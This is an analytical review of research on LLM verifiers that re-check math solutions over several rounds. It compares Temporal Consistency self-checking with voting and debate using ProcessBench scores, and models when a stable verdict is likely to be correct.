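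Training seems to affect how well a verifier performs when asked to check again. On 200 solutions from *ProcessBench*, ThinkPRM handled longer checking better than a prompted model with the same base, whose score fell after about 16,000 tokens. Reasoning models without such training often go wrong in long reviews. In a test of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one such model, accurate reviews usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while the lengths of inaccurate ones peaked at around 7,000 to 8,000. Some of these models kept trying new ways to check a solution until they ran out of tokens, and others repeated the same sentences.

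Starting a new response in each round lets the verifier escape such a loop, because the verifier begins again with the problem and a finished review. But it doesn't free the verifier from its earlier judgement. Khalifa and colleagues observed that a model can commit to a judgement too early when it reasons in writing. Once it had called one step wrong, it became more likely to call later steps wrong too. They saw this within single reviews, but a verdict pasted into the next prompt might have a similar influence.

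### Giving the review to a different model

The self-check prompt already describes the earlier review as someone else's work, so a developer could send it unchanged to a different model. This might help with the third trace, where the verifiers share a blind spot. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification when the solver and verifier came from different model families, and the same may be true of a verifier and the model that checks its review.

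*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a model repeats when it answers the same question several times. The researchers tried four types of error detection, and all four performed poorly on these errors. Because different models often repeat different errors, the researchers added information from a second model's hidden states, which significantly improved detection for three model families. This supports the idea of using another model, but the study didn't test asking that model for a written verdict.

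The second model has to be good enough for the task. In the debates between unequal models, the stronger one often gave up a correct verdict, and a correct verdict could also be lost here if a weaker model made the final check. Alternating between two models would also complicate the stopping rule, because a verdict that changes every round might mean only that the models disagree. The program would have to compare rounds by the same model.

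The second check can also examine each objection separately. Nie and colleagues use one component to propose errors, looking at the whole solution and then at smaller and smaller parts of it. A validator then takes the problem, the solution and one proposed error, and classifies the error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It judges each proposed error several times, and the solution's score is the highest share of "serious" judgements for any single proposed error. With gpt-oss-120b and at most 5% false rejections, this method caught 84.7% of the faulty solutions on *Hard2Verify*, compared with 69.2% for a vote over plain checks.

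The validator can reject a bad objection, but it can't find an error that the first component missed. If that component proposes no errors, the solution passes without a second check. Temporal Consistency rechecks approvals as well as objections, so a verifier gets another chance to find what it missed.

### Other rules for when to stop

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) uses a stricter rule, accepting a proof only if the verifier passes it in five out of five runs. A single objection blocks acceptance, as under the any-flag rule, but a separate step reviews the objections and can discard mistaken ones. Temporal Consistency, by contrast, treats −1 like any other verdict and can accept a solution while some of its verifiers still object. The researchers' impression from long use is that their verifier seldom misses critical errors,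 but they give no measured rates.

Two papers from 2026 let the number of rounds vary in debates about questions with known answers. In *Meta-Moderator*, a trained model decides after each round whether the debate should continue, and then chooses the final answer. The researchers tested these two jobs separately, with Llama 3.1 8B as the debater. On competition problems, the full system scored 35.8%. When the trained model only chose the answer, after a fixed three rounds, the score was 28.0%. When it only decided when to stop, the score was 29.4% if a majority vote chose the answer and 33.6% if another language model did. Temporal Consistency also ends with a majority vote, so a better way of choosing among the last verdicts might improve it even with the same number of rounds.

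*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts a classic statistical test that collects evidence until there is enough to decide. After each round, a language model rates how closely the debaters' positions agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. The user sets two target error rates, and a formula converts them into stopping thresholds. The researchers present this as a way to control how much computation is used and say that it doesn't improve an answer by itself.

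The same kind of test could replace Temporal Consistency's three-round requirement, which Guo and colleagues call a heuristic. But the classic test's guarantees assume that each observation is independent, and a verifier's new verdict isn't independent when it has just read its last one. The error rates would also describe mistakes about whether the verifiers agree rather than whether their verdict is correct, so a unanimous wrong verdict, as in the third trace, would pass the test easily.

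## What the direct comparison found

Guo and colleagues compared self-checking with a single pass, a majority vote and a debate, using six models and three test sets. Self-checking had the highest balanced F1 in all 18 combinations of model and test set. With GPT-4o, however, self-checking led on *ProcessBench* because it accepted more correct solutions, while debate located more of the errors.

The study appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in the proceedings of EMNLP, a language processing conference, that November. The main scores are the same in both versions. Tables in the preprint's appendix split each score into errors located and correct solutions accepted. The conference version omits these tables but adds a test of the stopping rule.

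### The main scores

The vote, the debate and self-checking all used five verifiers. These are the balanced F1 scores on *ProcessBench*:

| Model | Single pass | Vote | Debate | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 54.8 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 71.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 48.9 | 57.6 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 35.5 |
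| Mistral 7B | 20.3 | 17.6 | 17.7 | 22.5 |

R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Llama-8B are small reasoning models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger model R1. Debate beat the vote for five of the six models, but by less than a point for four of those five.

On the other two test sets, the scores were as follows, with MathCheck* first in each cell and PRM800K second:

| Model | Single pass | Vote | Debate | Self-checking |
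|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 / 41.6 | 89.0 / 42.6 | 90.8 / 50.7 | 91.8 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.8 / 34.0 | 80.4 / 37.9 | 79.9 / 38.0 | 84.8 / 39.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.0 / 46.2 | 89.3 / 55.1 | 84.8 / 51.2 | 89.5 / 57.7 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 35.9 / 21.2 | 35.5 / 41.7 | 56.7 / 46.7 | 82.5 / 50.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3 / 2.4 | 5.9 / 6.8 | 6.8 / 2.6 | 60.2 / 22.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.4 / 13.0 | 26.3 / 12.1 | 26.2 / 12.1 | 37.4 / 13.3 |

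A larger distilled model, R1-Qwen-14B, gained 10.6 points over its single pass on ProcessBench, 3.7 on MathCheck* and 8.6 on PRM800K. Guo and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to DeepSeek-R1's.

They also claim that self-checking lets the 7B and 8B models outperform GPT-4o and every 70B or 72B model that Zheng and colleagues tested. The claim holds for the 70B and 72B models, the best of which scored 61.2. Both small models also beat GPT-4o's single pass, but only R1-Qwen-7B beat the 69.1 that GPT-4o reached with self-checking; R1-Llama-8B scored 67.2.

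With GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and R1-Qwen-7B, self-checking had a larger lead over debate on the two olympiad parts of *ProcessBench* (roughly 4, 5 and 12 points, respectively) than on the two easier parts (roughly 1, 2 and 8). These results fit the researchers' claim that the advantage of self-checking is clearer on hard problems. The results for R1-Llama-8B, the model in their chart, do not, since its lead was 13.9 points on the easier parts and 5.4 on the olympiad parts.

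### GPT-4o found more errors through debate

In this table of GPT-4o's results, the first number in each cell is the exact-location rate and the second is the acceptance rate:

| Part of ProcessBench | Single pass | Vote | Debate | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.0 / 90.2 | 73.4 / 93.3 | 77.8 / 93.3 | 74.9 / 94.8 |
| MATH | 53.4 / 77.1 | 53.9 / 82.5 | 61.4 / 77.0 | 58.1 / 90.1 |
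| OlympiadBench | 44.8 / 67.0 | 48.3 / 72.8 | 53.7 / 59.5 | 45.8 / 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 46.4 / 65.1 | 49.2 / 71.4 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 48.7 / 86.3 |

Debate located the most errors on all four parts, and on the two olympiad parts the vote also located slightly more than self-checking. Self-checking won on balanced F1 because GPT-4o wrongly rejected far fewer correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, the share of correct solutions it accepted rose from 67.0% in a single pass to 86.7%, while its exact-location rate rose by only one point. On GSM8K, where there were few false rejections to remove, debate had the higher balanced F1, 84.8 against 83.7.

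The OlympiadBench percentages are consistent with a set of 661 faulty and 339 correct solutions. In that set, debate located 355 errors, 52 more than the 303 that self-checking located. But debate also rejected about 137 correct solutions, about 92 more than the 45 that self-checking rejected.

The better choice depends on how common errors are. If a share π of the solutions is faulty, the share of right verdicts is

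π × exact-location rate + (1 − π) × acceptance rate

At GPT-4o's OlympiadBench rates, debate judges more solutions correctly than self-checking only if more than about 77% of the solutions are faulty. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were faulty, debate would locate about eight more errors than self-checking but reject about 245 more correct solutions. Debate would then be a poor choice for someone who has to read every rejected solution, but a reasonable one if a missed error would do serious harm.

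For GPT-4o, then, "better at identifying errors" mostly means raising fewer false alarms, possibly because these are easier to remove by rereading. When Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, its false rejections varied much more from one reading to the next than its missed errors did. A verifier that rereads will often drop an objection it raised by chance, but it will often miss the same errors again.

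The tables don't include the detection rate, which is the share of faulty solutions each method rejected. Debate made GPT-4o more likely to object to correct solutions, so it probably also led the model to reject more of the faulty ones. Debate's advantage could therefore be larger in detecting errors than in locating them.

### The other models gained in different ways

Averaging the four parts of *ProcessBench* gives these location and acceptance rates, in rounded percentages:

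| Model | Single pass | Vote | Debate | Self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54 / 75 | 56 / 80 | 62 / 72 | 57 / 89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44 / 66 | 45 / 69 | 50 / 61 | 50 / 70 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 43 / 77 | 52 / 86 | 50 / 80 | 58 / 93 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 39 / 24 | 56 / 45 | 56 / 60 | 58 / 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 / 4 | 29 / 3 | 37 / 3 | 28 / 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 / 20 | 10 / 70 | 10 / 71 | 19 / 30 |

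R1-Qwen-7B provides the strongest evidence for self-checking. With self-checking, it located more errors on every part of *ProcessBench* than with a vote or a debate, and on average it also accepted more correct solutions. Its verdicts therefore became more accurate, since a verifier that only became stricter or more lenient would improve one rate and worsen the other. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern against the vote, with smaller gains. Compared with debate, self-checking helped it accept many more correct solutions while locating about as many errors.

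For R1-Llama-8B, most of the gain over the vote came from accepting more correct solutions. The same was true of Llama 3.1 8B, whose acceptance rate rose from 3% to 49% while its location rate barely changed. Mistral 7B accepted fewer correct solutions after self-checking than after a vote (30%, down from 70%), but its location rate rose from 10% to 19%.

The first round of self-checking uses the same prompt as the vote, so these two large shifts must have come from the later rounds, which use a different prompt. Because the shifts are 40 points or more and go in opposite directions, they seem more likely to be effects of the new instructions on two weak models than corrected mistakes. The published scores can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include a test of the new instructions without an earlier review.

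### What the later rounds and the stopping rule contributed

Guo and colleagues took the method apart with R1-Llama-8B on *ProcessBench*:

| Version | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| Single pass | 29.3 |
| Five verifiers, no rechecking (q = 0) | 48.9 |
| One verifier, rechecking over several rounds | 53.5 |
| Five verifiers, one round of rechecking (q = 1) | 55.1 |
| Five verifiers, q = 2 | 66.2 |
| Five verifiers, q = 3 (the full method) | 67.2 |

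The researchers present the rise from 48.9 to 67.2 as evidence that verdicts become more accurate when the majority must hold for more rounds (a higher q). But q = 0 is a plain majority vote with no rechecking, so the 18.3-point gain combines the benefit of rechecking with the benefit of waiting for a stable verdict. The first round of rechecking adds 6.2 points, raising q from 1 to 2 adds 11.1, and raising it to 3 adds only 1.0.

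The step from q = 1 to q = 2 is the most informative. Under the published algorithm, the q = 1 version always stops after round 2. The q = 2 version also stops there if the majority verdict is the same as in round 1 and its share hasn't fallen. Apart from any random variation between runs, the 11.1-point difference must therefore have come from continuing to check solutions that were still unsettled after round 2.

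A single verifier that repeatedly rechecked its own verdict scored 4.6 points higher than five verifiers that each read the solution once. This supports rechecking, since the single verifier could stop after as few as three calls.

The conference version tests the stopping rule more directly. R1-Qwen-7B ran once with the rule and once without it, in which case all five verifiers continued for the full ten rounds:

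| Test set | With the rule | Average rounds | Without the rule (10 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathCheck* | 89.5 | 3.13 | 88.4 |
| ProcessBench | 71.3 | 3.32 | 71.3 |
| PRM800K | 57.7 | 3.55 | 53.7 |

The rule's clear benefit is that it requires less computation. On *ProcessBench* it cut the number of rounds by two thirds without changing the score. Runs averaged 3.32 rounds and none could stop before round 3, so at least about two thirds of the solutions settled by then.

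The researchers suggest that rechecking beyond this point can overturn a correct verdict. The four-point drop on PRM800K fits this explanation, but it represents only ten or eleven solutions if one of the two rates stayed the same. No similar drop appeared on *ProcessBench*, which is more than ten times as large.

### A weak starting point

Several of the most striking gains are for R1-Llama-8B, which scored only 29.3 on *ProcessBench* in a single pass in the study by Guo and colleagues. *DeepCritic* (2025), a study on training verifiers to write more careful critiques, also reports single-pass results for both distilled models, and its four scores for R1-Llama-8B average 59.5. That is higher than Guo and colleagues' scores for the vote (48.9) and the debate (57.6). Self-checking, at 67.2, would still lead this higher single-pass score, but by about 8 points instead of 38.

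The two studies' results differ mainly in how often the model accepted correct solutions. In a single pass, R1-Llama-8B accepted an average of 72% of them in *DeepCritic* and 24% in the other study. On the grade-school problems, the rates were 79.3% and 24.4%.

Those grade-school solutions are also the correct half of MathCheck*. Guo and colleagues highlight a 46.6-point gain on MathCheck*, where R1-Llama-8B improved from 35.9 to 82.5. Replacing their single-pass acceptance rate with the other team's 79.3%, while keeping their location rate, would raise the starting score to 73.0 and cut the gain to 9.5 points.

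Part of the problem could be greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next word. Guo and colleagues say they used it for their single pass. Khalifa and colleagues observed that reasoning models can start repeating themselves during long reviews. Greedy decoding makes it harder to break out of such a loop. A review that never reaches a verdict counts as a failure whether the solution is faulty or correct, which would explain why both rates were so low. However, Guo and colleagues' appendix also gives a temperature of 0.7 for the first round of "all methods", so it is unclear whether the single pass was greedy.

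Greedy decoding can't explain the grade-school result, because the vote used sampled readings and still accepted only 22.8% of those correct solutions. It accepted 58.7% of the correct ones on OlympiadBench, which is odd because those problems are harder. Something in the first-round setup seems to have handicapped this model, and the later rounds removed the handicap. The ablation, the scores for different values of q and one of the cost curves all used R1-Llama-8B, so they may overstate how much rechecking helps a verifier that works properly from the start.

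The results for R1-Qwen-7B are less affected. Its four single-pass scores average 61.3 in *DeepCritic*, compared with 54.8 here, and a vote over eight readings raised the *DeepCritic* average to 68.6. Self-checking scored 71.3 here, so its lead over voting shrinks from 6.5 points to 2.7 when measured against the *DeepCritic* vote. Self-checking might also have scored higher in the *DeepCritic* setup, so 2.7 isn't a reliable estimate of the gap either. The vote over eight readings also improved both of the model's rates over its single pass, so rechecking isn't the only method that can improve both.

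### Unequal budgets

Self-checking could take 15 to 50 model calls per solution, compared with 5 for voting and 10 for debate. The stopping rule kept R1-Qwen-7B's average at about 16 to 18 calls, still more than three times as many as voting. Guo and colleagues describe the comparison as fair because each method had five verifiers, but a user's cost depends on the number of calls and tokens.

More computation didn't always raise the score. With R1-Qwen-7B, the debate used twice as many calls as the vote and scored lower. Self-checking scored no higher with 50 calls than with 17. A user limited to a fixed number of calls would need to know what 17 independent readings would have scored, which neither result shows.

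The cost curves don't fill this gap. One chart plots each method's score with each model against its cost in dollars per problem, using prices from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. Dollar costs are a better measure than call counts because they include the longer prompts of later rounds. But the vote still had only five readings, so its lower scores on the chart also came at a lower cost.

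A second chart shows cost and balanced F1 for R1-Llama-8B at different values of q and the maximum number of rounds. Cost ranges from about 0.12 to 0.20 cents per problem, and balanced F1 from about 64.5 to 67.5. The researchers conclude that more computation generally brings better results. The chart can help a user tune self-checking, but it can't show whether the money would be better spent on more votes, because every point on it is a version of self-checking.

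Only the self-checking prompt warns that an earlier review may be wrong, so some of the difference between self-checking and debate could also come from the prompts rather than from keeping the verifiers apart.

The study also leaves out the any-flag rule, which Huang and colleagues found more effective than majority voting on proofs. The rule would probably have done badly on balanced F1, because GPT-4o already rejected a third of the correct OlympiadBench solutions in a single pass, and that share would almost certainly have grown if any one of five readings could reject a solution. For a user who cares mainly about finding errors, though, the any-flag rule or a threshold of two objections would have been a stronger baseline than the majority vote.

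### Leads that depend on a few solutions

The PRM800K test has only 73 correct solutions among its 300, so a few verdicts can decide a comparison. GPT-4o mini scored 39.0 with self-checking and 38.0 with debate. It located 78 of the 227 errors with each method, but accepted 33 correct solutions with self-checking and 31 with debate, so the lead comes entirely from two solutions. Even if the methods differed on only two correct solutions, and each difference was equally likely to favour either method, both would favour self-checking a quarter of the time.

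Other narrow wins are just as fragile. With R1-Qwen-7B, the 0.2-point lead over the vote on MathCheck* comes from locating two more of the 516 errors while accepting one fewer of the 193 correct solutions. With GPT-4o, the 0.9-point lead over debate on PRM800K comes from accepting eight more correct solutions while locating six fewer errors. This is the same trade-off as on *ProcessBench*, but there are too few solutions to say much about its size.

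Guo and colleagues ran every experiment once, and the verifiers' sampling is partly random, so a second run could reverse the smallest leads. It is unlikely to reverse the larger differences on *ProcessBench*, such as the difference of 92 between GPT-4o's two counts of correct OlympiadBench solutions accepted.

The researchers acknowledge that the extra rounds require more computation and that the method may not carry over to tasks outside mathematics. They add that the method may reinforce faulty reasoning if the model has a systematic bias, and they recommend that future work explore outside checks or human oversight.

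### Tests on newer models

No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison, and all the models in it date from January 2025 or earlier. Newer studies have tested voting and debate, but their designs don't isolate the effect of self-checking.

*SLMJury* (2026) has small language models from the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families judge answers by voting and by debate. In the debates, three judges first give separate verdicts. In later rounds, each judge sees its own last verdict and the others', and the debate ends when all three agree or after five rounds. A judge's change of verdict could therefore come from rereading its own judgement or from reading another judge's.

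*VeRA* (2026) uses a newer model, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, to compare a single judge with a debate among five copies of the model. Each copy has a different task, such as checking whether a theorem applies or solving the problem independently. In every round, each copy must respond to an opposing claim and carry out a new concrete check. This requirement addresses a weakness of self-checking, where a verifier can repeat its last review. But the copies also receive the current vote and one another's messages, and they judge final answers rather than the steps of a solution.

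*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) gives a reason to have verifiers vote separately at first. Seven judges voted on 600 candidates without seeing one another's verdicts, and the majority was right 82.2% of the time. It was right on only 65.3% of the 98 candidates where the vote was close, compared with 85.5% of the rest, so a close vote was a useful warning that the verdict might be wrong. When the judges then read short excerpts of one another's reasoning, a single round of debate removed much of that disagreement, and a user who saw only the final votes would have missed the warning.

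## When a stable verdict is a correct one, and how to test it

Temporal Consistency relies on verifiers dropping wrong verdicts more readily than right ones. If they don't, a verdict may hold for three rounds only because the verifier keeps making the same mistake. Researchers can test this by counting how often verdicts change from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which final scores don't show.

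### A model with two rates

Suppose a verifier judges many solutions and then re-checks its own verdicts. Each re-check repairs a wrong verdict with probability r and spoils a right one with probability s. If a share a of the verdicts is right before a re-check, the share afterwards is

a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × r

As an illustration, let 60% of the first verdicts be right, with r = 0.3 and s = 0.1. Out of 100 verdicts, the first re-check keeps 54 of the 60 right ones and repairs 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 66%. The second re-check raises it to about 70%, and further rounds bring it ever closer to 75%, where repairs and spoiled verdicts cancel out. For any pair of rates, that level is

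r / (r + s)

Re-checking therefore helps only a verifier that starts below that level. With the same rates, a verifier that started at 90% would drop to 84% after one re-check.

Of the 60 right verdicts, about 49 stay the same through two re-checks (60 × 0.9²), and of the 40 wrong ones, about 20 do (40 × 0.7²). These stable verdicts are right 71% of the time, compared with 60% for all verdicts at the start and 70% for all verdicts after two re-checks, changed or not. Most of the improvement in this example comes from correcting wrong verdicts, and selecting only the stable verdicts adds little.

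If r is only 0.05, about 36 of the 40 wrong verdicts survive, and a stable verdict is right 57% of the time, less often than a first verdict. Each re-check that a verdict survives multiplies the odds that it is right by (1 − s) / (1 − r). This factor is above 1 only when s is smaller than r, so stability is evidence of correctness only when re-checks overturn right verdicts less often than wrong ones.

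Real verifiers also have blind spots, which a single repair rate r doesn't capture. Suppose that half of the wrong verdicts have a 60% chance of repair at each re-check and the other half never change. The average r in the first re-check is still 0.3, and a verdict that survives two re-checks is right 68% of the time. After ten re-checks, however, about 21 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones have never changed, so a stable verdict is right only 51% of the time, compared with 95% if r were 0.3 for every wrong verdict. Waiting longer makes stability worse evidence here because more right verdicts are overturned while half of the wrong ones never change. The example is harsh in assuming that every right verdict is equally fragile, since some of those probably never change either.

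### The same model for revised answers

Several teams have published this model for a related task, in which a language model revises its own answer to a question. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, write the accuracy after t rounds as

accuracy = U − α^t × (U − starting accuracy)

where U is r / (r + s) and α is 1 − r − s. In the first illustration, α is 0.6, so each re-check removes 40% of the remaining distance to 75%. The researchers estimated the rates from one round of revision, predicted the later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds for eight models. The curves matched closely. When they changed the starting accuracy artificially, the models still ended at the same level.

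A good fit to average accuracy doesn't show that the model works for individual verdicts. For a single question, the derivation assumes little more than that the LLM sees only its latest answer. For a whole test set, it also assumes that r and s stay the same from round to round. They may change, because the LLM tends to fix the easy mistakes first, leaving the harder ones for later rounds. Yang and colleagues found that the rates were roughly constant in their data, but their LLMs only answered the question again and didn't review a long argument.

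*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) give the condition for a gain in another form: r / s must exceed a / (1 − a). At 75% accuracy, r must be more than three times s, and at 95%, more than 19 times s. A re-check that helps on hard problems can therefore do harm on easy ones, even if r and s stay the same.

Reitich doesn't apply the model to a single check of an answer, because the first measurement would be whether the answer is right and the second would be whether the judge calls it right. Successive self-checking avoids this mismatch because the measurement before and after each re-check is whether the verdict agrees with the label.

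It is less clear that rates from one round can predict the next. Reitich tested this with two different steps. Mistral revised its answer after reading a solution by Llama 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 then checked the result and could replace it. Multiplying the rates for the two steps predicted the combined change well on average, but was off by up to 13 percentage points in one group of problems. For verifiers, the text of a review may matter as well as whether its verdict is right. A hesitant approval is probably easier to overturn than one with a full calculation, so the rates need measuring in every round.

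### How often answers get better or worse

In 2023, Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer without outside feedback, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7% over two rounds, and Llama 2 70B from 62.0% to 36.5%. The researchers tried three review prompts with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised accuracy.

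GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the questions. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than a wrong answer correct.

The published totals barely constrain GPT-4's repair rate. Reitich points out that GPT-4 had 191 right answers out of 200 before the first review and 183 afterwards. It may have repaired none of the nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17. Even a perfect repair rate couldn't have offset the loss of more than nine right answers.

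These failures matter for verifiers because finding the mistake seems to be the harder half of self-correction, and a verifier has to find mistakes even though it doesn't have to write a better solution. A 2023 paper on locating mistakes in reasoning states its conclusion in its title, which begins *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*.

Newer models give a more mixed picture. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models, some of them trained for reasoning. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 models on GSM8K, the grade-school set, and for 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. Zhang's counts for five cases also give the level at which repairs and spoiled answers would cancel out:

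| Model and question set | Right at first | r | s | r / (r + s) | Change after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 points |
| R1-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% | −0.3 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 points |

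Llama 3.1 8B gained the most but also changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones. Its starting accuracy is suspiciously low, since Chen and colleagues measured well over 80% for the same model on GSM8K. As with R1-Llama-8B in the study by Guo and colleagues, much of the gain may come from undoing whatever lowered its accuracy in the first round.

The two reasoning models, R1-Qwen-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, changed few right answers to wrong ones. This may be an effect of their training, but OLMo 3.1 32B, which isn't a reasoning model, changed even fewer on the other question set. Phi-4-reasoning-plus ran out of its 1,024 reasoning tokens on about half of its first answers, so its rates may not hold when it can finish its reasoning.

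Further rounds usually add little. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy stayed mostly flat after the first of five rounds, and a model could repair a mistake in one round and then make a different one later. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found almost no new information in revisions after the first.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) describes an exception. GPT-3.5 and Claude had repaired 68% and 61% of their errors by the third round, while DeepSeek stopped at 20% after the first. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, and a slip is easier to notice on rereading than a wrong approach. If the same is true of verifiers, a better one may start out more accurate but have a lower r.

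The rates also depend on what the model reads before it revises. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only its own program, and 100 when it also saw material from Mistral. This somewhat supports keeping verifiers apart, as Guo and colleagues do. But the test included no failing programs, so it can't show how many Llama would have repaired with the extra material.

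### Re-checks inside a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models often re-check their work without being asked. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the steps in solutions by four such models. Often a third or more of the steps were reflections on the model's own work. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, 40–58% of these reflections re-checked an earlier result, while most of the others changed the approach. Between 85% and 95% of the re-checks confirmed the result.

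A re-check can confirm most results and still be working properly. If 95 of 100 intermediate results are right, even a perfect re-check of all 100 will confirm 95. To estimate r, one must know how many results were wrong before the check, which can't be determined from the share of confirmations.

A second experiment gives better evidence that many of the re-checks were redundant. When a model began a re-check, a program looked up similar earlier ones. If those had rarely found errors, the program prompted the model to move on. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% without lowering accuracy.

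In these re-checks, the model revisits steps in a solution it is still writing. A verifier that reasons this way has already re-checked part of its work by the time it returns its first verdict. An extra round may then help it less than it would help an older model, as Lu and colleagues suggest for models that check their own solutions.

### How steady verdicts are

Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B as a verifier over independent readings and found that its missed errors recurred much more than its false rejections did.

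If re-checks follow the same pattern, an objection that survives them is more informative to a user than an approval that does. Suppose a verifier checks 100 correct and 100 faulty solutions, and at first approves 80 of the correct ones and 60 of the faulty ones. At each re-check, it withdraws half of its remaining mistaken objections and 10% of its justified ones, and reverses 5% of both its correct and its mistaken approvals. After two re-checks, 87% of the objections that never changed are right, compared with 67% of all the initial objections. Of the approvals that never changed, 57% are right, the same share as at first.

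The results for GPT-4o suggest the same thing. On OlympiadBench, self-checking accepted about 47 more of the 339 correct solutions than the vote did, but located 16 fewer of the errors in the 661 faulty ones. If the vote is treated as the first round of self-checking, which is only roughly right because the runs were separate, the later rounds produced a net gain in right verdicts on correct solutions and a net loss on faulty ones. Reitich's reasoning about totals also bounds the changes on correct solutions. The vote had wrongly rejected 92 of them, so the later rounds fixed between 47 and 92 of those verdicts and spoiled between 0 and 45 right ones.

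A model judge can also contradict itself when nothing relevant has changed. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose among four candidate answers to each of 200 problems, with randomness switched off. With the original answer listed first, it chose that answer 79% of the time. After the candidates were reshuffled, it chose the original answer only 28% of the time and still favoured whichever candidate came first.

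The effect on accuracy was smaller, a drop from 79.5% to 77.0% (five problems), because all four candidates agreed on 91 of the problems. The judge in this test chose between answers and did not assess individual steps. Still, a judge that always sees the candidates in the same order can look steady because of that order, and a verifier that always sees its earlier review in the same place might look steady because of that placement.

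Perfect consistency doesn't guarantee correctness either. *Too Consistent to Detect* examined factual answers and counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. As models grew larger, their other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases.

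Measuring the spread of repeated answers separated correct answers well from errors that were not self-consistent, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For self-consistent errors, the scores were between 0.36 and 0.54, which is almost inevitable because the researchers selected these errors for having no spread. The result on model size is more informative because it suggests that better verifiers may still make some mistakes every time.

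### Recording every change

To find out whether stable verdicts are correct, a tester needs solutions with trusted labels and a log of each verifier's verdict in every round, not just the majority verdict. The verifiers should continue to the last round even when the stopping rule would have ended the process earlier, so that the tester can apply the rule to the log afterwards and see what the extra rounds would have changed.

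The log should also mark verdicts that a program filled in. Zhang found that OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, but the model had explicitly chosen to keep its answer on 869 problems, and a default rule had kept it on another 432. If a verifier's output is unreadable and the program repeats the last verdict, the log will show stability that didn't come from the verifier.

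The rates r and s should be measured separately for faulty and correct solutions, because a single pair for all solutions can hide why accuracy improves. For example, a verifier might drop 20% of its objections at each re-check, whether or not they are justified, and never withdraw an approval. If it starts by catching 70% of faulty solutions and accepting 70% of correct ones, after three re-checks it accepts 85% of the correct ones but catches only 36% of the faulty ones. If one solution in ten is faulty, its overall accuracy still rises from 70% to about 80%, even though the re-checks added no information about the mathematics.

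When the verifier has to locate the error in a faulty solution, it can pass the solution, flag the wrong step or flag the right one. Counting all nine combinations of verdicts before and after review separates these changes. It also catches a verifier that moves from one wrong step to another, so that its verdict has changed but is still incorrect.

The rates may also differ by difficulty. Reitich tested arithmetic at five depths. One pair of rates for all depths predicted overall accuracy well when the mixture of depths stayed the same. When he changed the mixture to a single depth, the predictions from that pair were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 3.8 when each depth had its own rates. A tester who measures r and s mostly on grade-school solutions should therefore not expect the same values on olympiad proofs.

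### A control without the earlier verdict

A verifier that changes its verdict in round 2 may be responding to its earlier review, or just to the new prompt. Huang and colleagues found such a prompt effect in a text-writing task, where self-correction with prompts from earlier work raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. A better first prompt raised the score to 81.8 without self-correction, and adding self-correction lowered it to 75.1. The earlier gain had come from instructions that the first prompt should have contained.

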